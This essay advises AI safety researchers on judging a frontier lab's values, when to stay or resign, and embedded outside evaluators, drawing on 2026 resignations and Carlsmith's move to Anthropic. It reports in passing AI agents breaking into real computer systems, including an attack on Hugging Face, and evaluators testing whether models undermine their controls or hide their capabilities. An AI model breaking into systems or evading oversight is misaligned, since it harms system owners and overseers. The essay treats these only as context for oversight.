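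Signing the letter took less courage than it might seem, at least for some. Senior executives signed, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter by the day after it appeared. Staff were asking the US government for help and did not ask their employers to give anything up. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

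OpenAI and Anthropic changed their conduct somewhat that summer, though not only because of the letter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated tests in which their models had broken into real computer systems. She linked this partly to growing concern among staff. But the incidents were themselves a strong reason to pause, and on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

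### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic in September with a series of posts on X. He was not a safety researcher, having spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Forlini (2026) gives the date as September 8, a Tuesday, and MPR News and Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also give Tuesday. Nolan wrote that he posted on a Monday, which is probably a mistake.

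Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, but for different reasons. OpenAI's staff, he said, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well and raced anyway because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. He agreed with them about the danger but couldn't accept their response to it.

He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually make it do so (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). He had been there only four months, which limits what he could have seen. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, so he had something to lose by criticizing it.

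Two senior people at Anthropic then publicly agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models' reasoning, wrote that employees with more seniority were more concerned. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

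Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Amodei had all signed the July letter six weeks earlier. They shared a fear and had made the same request to the government, but they did not all make the same decision. According to Stanciuc, Coxon and Hubinger disagreed about whether the argument for racing was good enough to keep working under, and only Hubinger decided that it was.

Their disagreement may be partly about facts, such as what rivals would do if Anthropic slowed down. But Coxon also thought that companies shouldn't be making this choice for everyone, and better forecasts of OpenAI's behaviour wouldn't remove that objection. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his view that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

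### Attention and changed conduct

By September 13, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to paddo, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's in February 2026. paddo thinks Coxon's post drew more views because colleagues confirmed what he said. That is plausible, since a company can dismiss a departing employee's claims more easily than those of its own head of alignment science. But the public had also just learned that AI agents had broken into real companies, and the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted.

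The companies' next steps are harder to credit to him. On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like its employees', to check whether it kept its safety commitments and to report incidents. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would match this. Amodei told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. In November he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators.

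Letting in outside evaluators is a real change in conduct, and it came four days after the resignation. Amodei said he took his new position because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not give Coxon's post as a reason. He also tied his plan to "pacing the frontier", a phrase he linked to the July letter. A company is unlikely to work out such a commitment in four days, so Coxon may have affected the timing or the reception of the essay more than its content.

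The commitment also isn't what Coxon asked for. He wrote that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, so Forlini was a little unfair to complain that he never said what anyone should do about the danger. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That seems right about Amodei's statement but too harsh on the evaluators, who can find out things that Anthropic might prefer to keep quiet.

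A resignation is more likely to have changed a company's conduct if the company had resisted the change beforehand and had no other obvious reason to make it. This describes the case of OpenAI's agreements with departing staff fairly well, but not that of Anthropic's evaluators, because Anthropic had already said that it was prioritising safety over speed when the two conflicted, and several of its leaders had signed the July letter.

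### Robinson, and two people who left over other values

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had also signed the letter. He resigned around the start of October, days after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach inevitably produces failures, which become more serious as models become more capable.

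Robinson wrote that the people he had worked with were smart, worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that the company was rushing from one launch to the next and not taking enough care (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He objected to OpenAI's dominant habits rather than his colleagues' intentions. Hiring more conscientious people would do little to change those habits if the new staff had to keep the same schedule.

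OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. In the same week it shelved the launch of a new model that had failed the company's safety tests. Robinson wanted this kind of care, but OpenAI shelved the launch because of the test results. His essay may still have made it more awkward for OpenAI to go back on the promises in its reply.

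Others have left over values that have little to do with extinction. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew, she argued that people had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree, and that advertising would give the company strong incentives to break its own advertising rules. OpenAI said it would label the ads and not let them influence answers. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over a military contract.

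Hitzig and Kalinowski objected to particular business decisions. Outsiders can see whether a company runs ads or keeps a contract more easily than they can see whether it is gambling with people's lives. But one employee's departure may not reverse either decision, because the company still has the money or powerful allies it gained. Hitzig's main fear was also about the future, so OpenAI could keep every promise about ads for a year without proving her wrong.

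Their cases are a warning to candidates who judge value fit only by views on catastrophic risk. A researcher could agree with everyone at a lab about how likely AI is to kill people and still find, a year later, that she can't work for a company that sells ads or supplies an army.

### The argument for staying

Safety researchers who stay at a lab they think is reckless usually give some version of this argument:

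1. If she leaves, the lab will replace her with someone less careful, or with nobody.
2. The lab will then be more dangerous.
3. She couldn't reduce the risk by as much anywhere else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety researcher prevents 10 units of harm a year at a lab, that her replacement would prevent 7, and that she could prevent 4 at a nonprofit. If she stays, the total is 10. If she leaves, it is 11, because her replacement's 7 is added to her 4. With the other numbers unchanged, she should stay only if her replacement would prevent less than 6. But if the replacement would otherwise have done safety work worth 5 units somewhere else, the total is 15 if she stays and still 11 if she leaves.

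So the argument depends on who would replace her. A popular lab with hundreds of good applicants could probably find someone almost as careful. A lab that safety researchers avoid might find nobody, in which case her leaving would be a much greater loss. Kokotajlo's figures suggest OpenAI was closer to the second kind of lab in 2024, although he was counting people who were already working on AGI safety and may have left out new recruits.

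The argument is much weaker for someone like Coxon, whose work mainly made models more capable. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, nevertheless asked whether he would have done more good by raising his concerns inside the company. He might have if its leaders had listened to him, but they apparently already agreed with him about the danger, and it is hard to see what a recent hire could have told them that Hubinger couldn't.

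A further weakness is that the argument has the same form as the lab's own argument for racing, except that the researcher fears a careless replacement and the lab fears a careless rival. Every employee can reason this way, including those whose work does the most harm, and the argument can justify staying after any decision the lab makes. She can limit this by deciding in advance what would make her leave.

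Hirschman's railway example suggests a better reason to stay than the quality of her replacement. Even an equally careful newcomer will need time to earn her standing with colleagues, and her allies will be weaker until then. Hubinger and Marks got attention partly because they still worked at Anthropic. If everyone who shared Coxon's fear had left with him, fewer people inside the company could have confirmed what he said. But his resignation gave Hubinger and Marks the occasion to do so.

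Loyalty can also keep someone at a lab for too long. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he didn't regret joining OpenAI, where he had learned useful things and probably made a positive difference. He had been thinking about leaving before the crisis over Altman in November 2023, but stayed until the following April. "In retrospect, I should have just done it," he said of leaving.

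## Judging fit before accepting a job, and guarding against both risks

Kokotajlo considered leaving OpenAI for months before he did, and later wished he had left sooner. A candidate can reduce the chance of being in that position by studying a lab before she joins and deciding in advance what would make her leave.

The easiest information to get about a lab's values is mostly the least useful. A reasonable ranking, from most to least informative, is what the lab has given up for safety, what former staff say, what happened to people who objected, what current staff say in private, what the lab's published safety framework promises, and what interviewers say. No study has tested this order, and a frank interviewer could tell a candidate more than a guarded former employee.

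### What the lab has given up

A lab's sacrifice for safety is good evidence that it is careful, because careless labs seldom make one. If staff at 95% of careful labs and 90% of careless ones tell candidates that safety comes first, hearing this should make a candidate who thought a lab was equally likely to be either kind only about 51% confident that it is careful. If 40% of careful labs and 10% of careless ones have delayed an important release for months over a safety test, learning of such a delay should raise her confidence from 50% to 80%.

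She also needs to ask whether the lab would have done the same thing for another reason. OpenAI gave something up when it shelved a model that had failed its safety tests, but a company might also hold back an unreliable model to protect its reputation.

A recent sacrifice is also better evidence than an old one, especially if the lab's finances have changed since. Joe Carlsmith, whose own move to a lab is discussed below, believed that Anthropic had once made sacrifices to avoid advancing the most capable AI, and some early investors seem to have understood this as a commitment. Anthropic later competed to build the best models. Carlsmith thought its earlier reluctance was real but had given way to other considerations. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had filed to list its shares by late October 2026, and new shareholders may be less patient about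 delays. Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

### Former staff and people who objected

Former employees have seen how a lab makes decisions, and they no longer need their managers' approval. But they don't represent the whole staff, because people who are happy at a lab tend to stay. Some also can't speak freely. Like OpenAI, Anthropic used to have secret agreements that stopped people from criticising it, though it has dropped them. Accounts from people who gave something up deserve extra weight. Coxon, for example, told Mills that he left before any of his Anthropic equity vested.

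Former staff may also play down their criticism for good reasons. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on the AI industry, points out that a public attack puts pressure on a lab but may keep careful people from joining it. Someone who thinks such people could still improve the lab may therefore write a kind farewell message and be much franker in private. A candidate could ask several former employees the same question, such as "What was the last decision that a safety finding changed?", and include someone who left for an unrelated reason.

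What happened to people who objected is harder to interpret. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs at Anthropic after publicly agreeing with Coxon, while OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for reasons still in dispute. The Obsolete Newsletter also mentions reports that Altman tried to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board over an academic paper he thought too critical of the company's commitment to safety. But famous cases involve unusual people, and a lab sometimes has good reasons to dismiss someone who has also criticised it. An ordinary engineer who opposed a release and lost the argument would be a more useful example. If she still has interesting work a year later, other staff have less reason to keep quiet.

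### What current staff say in private

80,000 Hours expects most employees to be honest about why they think their work is good, but warns that they are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". Asking ten employees instead of one doesn't remove this bias, but asking about particular events helps more. For example, an employee who says her lab takes safety seriously may find it hard to name a test that delayed any of the lab's work.

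Staff can also be wrong about their own lab. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he told colleagues that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. If he was right, an employee who says that nobody can criticise the leadership may be describing a fear that few people have tested. But Brundage was a senior adviser whose job was to give executives his opinion, so a junior researcher might have faced worse consequences for speaking up.

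### Published frameworks and interviews

Many labs publish a framework that describes how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for every criterion would have scored 54%.

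One of the two criteria closest to what a candidate wants to know is risk culture, meaning whether awareness of risk is part of people's daily work. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on it. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, with 75%, for practices such as safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%.

The other was speak-up culture, or whether staff can safely report problems. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. In its framework, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report violations, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer who normally receives reports. It also promised not to use agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblower policy in its framework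 but didn't promise to protect people who used it from retaliation.

These scores rate documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. xAI scored well on speaking up, yet Stelling and colleagues note that it released its model Grok 4 without publishing the safety information its framework had promised. A lab with good habits and a short document would score lower than its conduct deserves. The scores also measure only whether a process exists, and an anonymous reporting channel is of little use if nobody trusts it. The study discloses that SaferAI, the organisation behind it, had helped G42 write its framework.

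Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of its oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Such changes make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has become less careful, though they don't prove that it has. A California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to promise less.

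A framework is still a useful source of interview questions. A candidate can ask whether anyone has used the anonymous channel and what changed afterwards. She shouldn't give much weight to an interviewer's enthusiasm, since both sides are trying to make a good impression, but if the interviewer can describe a case, she learns something she couldn't have learned from the document.

### How Miles Brundage's fit with OpenAI changed

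An accurate judgement of a lab can become wrong if the lab changes. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which was part of its appeal to Brundage. He was concerned when it created a for-profit arm in 2019, but it reassured him that the company had taken many steps to protect its mission and that many of his colleagues had already raised the same concerns. He wrote that this was "ultimately" a matter of culture and that he was thrilled to work with dozens of people who cared deeply about AI's effect on the world.

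By the time Brundage resigned in October 2024, both reassurances were weaker. OpenAI was reportedly trying to restructure as a for-profit company to keep $6.6 billion it had just raised. Its staff had also grown from about 770 to 1,700 in less than a year. Even if nobody had left, the 770 would have been only 45% of the company, and many had left. The Obsolete Newsletter checked four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020. Of the 29 authors then at OpenAI, some of whom may have been counted more than once, five were still there.

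Brundage left OpenAI wanting more independence. He wrote that the company's limits on what he could publish "have become too much", though he considered some limits reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's. He also said he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do. He didn't give a change in his colleagues as a reason for leaving. The Obsolete Newsletter suggests that he was more frustrated than he admitted, which is possible but speculative.

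His case involves both kinds of change that can end a good fit. The people around him changed, and the job no longer offered as much freedom as he wanted. He still told colleagues that they could have a very large effect at OpenAI and that it needed employees who cared about its mission. When he left, OpenAI dissolved his team, which had worked on preparing for human-level AI.

A candidate who trusts a lab because of some of its staff could write down their names. Each year, she can check how many of them are still at the lab and whether they still have any say in its decisions.

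### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith explained his decision to join Anthropic in November 2025 in unusual detail. He had spent years studying how dangerous advanced AI might be. He thought the technology that companies like Anthropic were building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might cause the disaster. In his view, no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any of them try.

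He joined anyway because he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. It could study the newest models, share what it learned, and warn governments credibly. He expected these benefits to outweigh its contribution to the race, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He also believed that someone could do good work at a lab that was harmful overall, so his decision didn't depend entirely on his opinion of the company.

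Carlsmith's job was to help write Claude's instructions. One objection to this work is that if the greatest danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, better instructions will do little to prevent it. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this argument, but he still thought the work was worth trying, and he expected to learn a great deal about how a lab operates.

He was more worried about misalignment than his typical colleague, so he also expected to put relatively less emphasis on other threats, such as governments using AI to oppress people. He could name such differences because he knew people at Anthropic and had followed its public record closely. But he had heard complaints of groupthink there, and of overconfidence about how far the company would put safety before profit. He found these complaints hard to assess from outside and planned to judge them after he arrived. Most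 candidates know less about a lab than he did and should expect to be at least as uncertain.

Carlsmith also took precautions against co-option. He had published many of his central views before joining, so he and others could compare them with his later ones. He planned to keep talking to people with different views about AI. But he wouldn't promise that his opinions would never move closer to his colleagues', because his colleagues might be right.

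Before he started, he and Anthropic agreed on what he could publish. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he said he would keep the communications staff informed about what he writes on AI. He recognised that confidentiality, social pressure and lack of time might still restrict him. He also told readers that he wouldn't feel obliged to defend Anthropic, or to speak out whenever he disagreed with it. That makes it easier for him to stay silent about a minor dispute without seeming to agree with Anthropic, and gives colleagues less reason to see each criticism as a betrayal.

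Carlsmith planned to live so that he would still be financially comfortable if he resigned or his Anthropic equity lost its value. He already owned shares in other companies whose value depended on AI, so an industry-wide slowdown could also cost him money. He acknowledged selfish as well as altruistic reasons for accepting the equity. He wanted to be able to donate, but also to help his family, perhaps raise children, and pay for his own future projects. He said he might give the equity up later, for instance if his influence at the company grew.

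He gave three reasons he might leave. He thought the most likely was that he would find more valuable work elsewhere. Being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted would also be a strong reason to go. And if he concluded that joining had been a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave.

Some readers were unconvinced by Carlsmith's explanation. One called it "a full justification for not working at Anthropic", accused him of rationalising, and thought he could have done more good as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently, which seems fairer, since he had set out the opposing case himself. But stating an objection doesn't answer it, and the suggestion about other work was serious. Carlsmith had said he wouldn't explain in public how he compared his options.

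Another reader asked why Carlsmith hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. He replied that he supported the right kind of global prohibition but was unsure what sort of public support it should require, and that he might still sign. Someone else thought it mattered more for him than for most employees to be visibly free of conflicts of interest, because people might one day need to rely on his judgement about whether Claude was safe.

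Readers also asked what would make it right for Anthropic to drop out of the race. He had written that such a time might come, and that he wished he were more confident the company would act on it, but he gave no test for recognising it, which leaves a gap in his precautions. He can easily notice if he has stopped writing, but his years at Anthropic may change the judgements he relies on to decide whether the company has become too dangerous.

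### Deciding in advance when to leave

A condition for leaving works best when someone else could check whether it has been met. If a researcher plans to leave "if the lab becomes reckless", she can always decide that it hasn't yet. She could instead plan to leave if the lab releases a model that failed one of the lab's own safety tests and doesn't explain the decision, or if she spends six months mainly on work that makes models more capable. A friend outside the lab could keep a copy of her conditions and ask her once a year whether any have been met. If she worries about revealing secrets to the friend, she can choose conditions that depend only on public events and on how she spends her time.

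She should copy out any promise that her condition for leaving depends on, because the lab may change it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its framework the commitments to pause even if no other company did, and published a long explanation. Someone who had planned to leave if Anthropic broke those commitments would then have had a condition that could no longer be met. If the explanation for such a change persuades her, she needn't resign, but she should consider the change as carefully as she would a broken promise.

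Precise conditions can also be wrong. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said no single level of capability would make him pause if he ran an AI company. He would want to know how good the safeguards were and whether the AI showed signs of trying to do harm. If that was unclear, he would ask whether pausing would lead other companies or governments to act. A researcher faces similar uncertainty about resigning. If one of her conditions is met, it may be wiser to reconsider the job, and stay only if she finds good reason to, than to resign automatically.

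Researchers also need to be able to leave. 80,000 Hours recommends keeping some savings and intellectual influences outside the company, and advises against socializing only with people whose income depends on its success. Some researchers can also arrange to work part of the time with a safety group elsewhere.

To avoid an adversarial relationship with the lab, a researcher can ask before accepting whom she may talk to outside it, what she may tell them, and who has to approve it, and get the answers in writing. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed disagreed with the company about these matters. She can also ask where to send objections to a release, so that her first one doesn't look like an attempt to bypass her manager. 80,000 Hours suggests spending almost all of one's working time on doing the job well, because criticism from a strong performer carries more weight.

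### Working inside a lab for an outside evaluator

Since autumn 2026, some researchers have been able to work inside a lab without being employed by it. Evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models a lab uses only internally, or depend on how well its staff monitor them.

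Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to employees'. The company gave six METR staff equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove some sensitive details. Anthropic also thinks evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though labs have provided access and free use of their models.

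OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but many researchers thought the arrangements announced on November 16 fell far short. None of the four organisations involved can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

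The terms differ between organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information from their reports, but may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can report the refusal.

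*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project by Transluce, another nonprofit, starting in early December. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. A third organisation, Goodfire, mainly helps OpenAI's researchers examine what happens inside models, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

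Such a job removes some of the pressures that lead to co-option. The researcher holds no shares in the lab, and her promotion doesn't depend on its managers. If she and the lab's staff disagree about AI, she can go back to colleagues who share her concerns. Her work can also inform the public. NPR credits outside evaluators with raising awareness of risks, and mentions a November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models.

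It doesn't make her fully independent. SE Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Anthropic's control is harder to fix than the social ties, because an evaluator can step aside from an assessment that involves a friend but can't force a private company to let her back in. A tactful evaluator who wants her access renewed may soften a report without anyone asking her to.

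Labs also have reasons to limit what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Stelling and colleagues had found that none of the twelve frameworks promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings, so a candidate should ask to see the actual agreement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so she should find out whether a job at a lab or an evaluator would delay a later move to the other.

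### A choice between two labs and an evaluator

Noor, an invented researcher, tests whether models hide what they can do. She has offers from Lab A, Lab B and an outside evaluator. Most people at Lab A share her concerns, and two of them already do similar work. Nobody at Lab B does such work, and its leaders doubt that it matters. The evaluator has temporary agreements to place staff in both labs, but it has too few people to do the work without her.

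She roughly estimates how many units of harm she would prevent in a year in each job. At Lab A, her tests would prevent 6, but her two colleagues would prevent 4 of those without her, which leaves 2. Lab A would also let her publish methods that other labs could copy, which she values at another 2, for a total of 4. At Lab B, her tests would prevent 8 if the leaders acted on them, which she thinks is only 25% likely, so she counts 2. At the evaluator, she would prevent 7 if the labs renewed its access and 1 if they didn't, because she could then test only released models. She puts the chance of renewal at 60%, which gives 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1, or 4.6.

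The evaluator comes out slightly ahead, but several facts could reverse this:

- If the chance of renewal is below 50%, Lab A is better.
- If her colleagues at Lab A would prevent only 3 units without her, Lab A rises to 5 and wins.
- If the chance that Lab B's leaders would act on her tests is above about 58%, Lab B is best.
- If the evaluator has another applicant who would do 80% as much, her own contribution there falls to about 0.9, and it becomes the worst choice.

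She can look into all of these before deciding. She can ask the evaluator to show her its agreements and tell her who else has applied. She can ask the two people at Lab A what they would do if she didn't join, and ask former staff of Lab B what happened to the last person who brought its leaders bad news.

The calculation leaves out how each job would affect her. Working at Lab B might exhaust her within a year, and working at Lab A might gradually convince her that its models are safer than they are. The evaluator might pay so much less that she couldn't build savings, which would make that job harder to leave too. If she owned shares in Lab A, she might have to sell them before she could assess it.

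If she chooses the evaluator, an obvious condition to set in advance is that at least one lab renews its access. She could decide now that if neither has done so by next summer, she will ask Lab A whether its offer still stands and check again who there does the same work.
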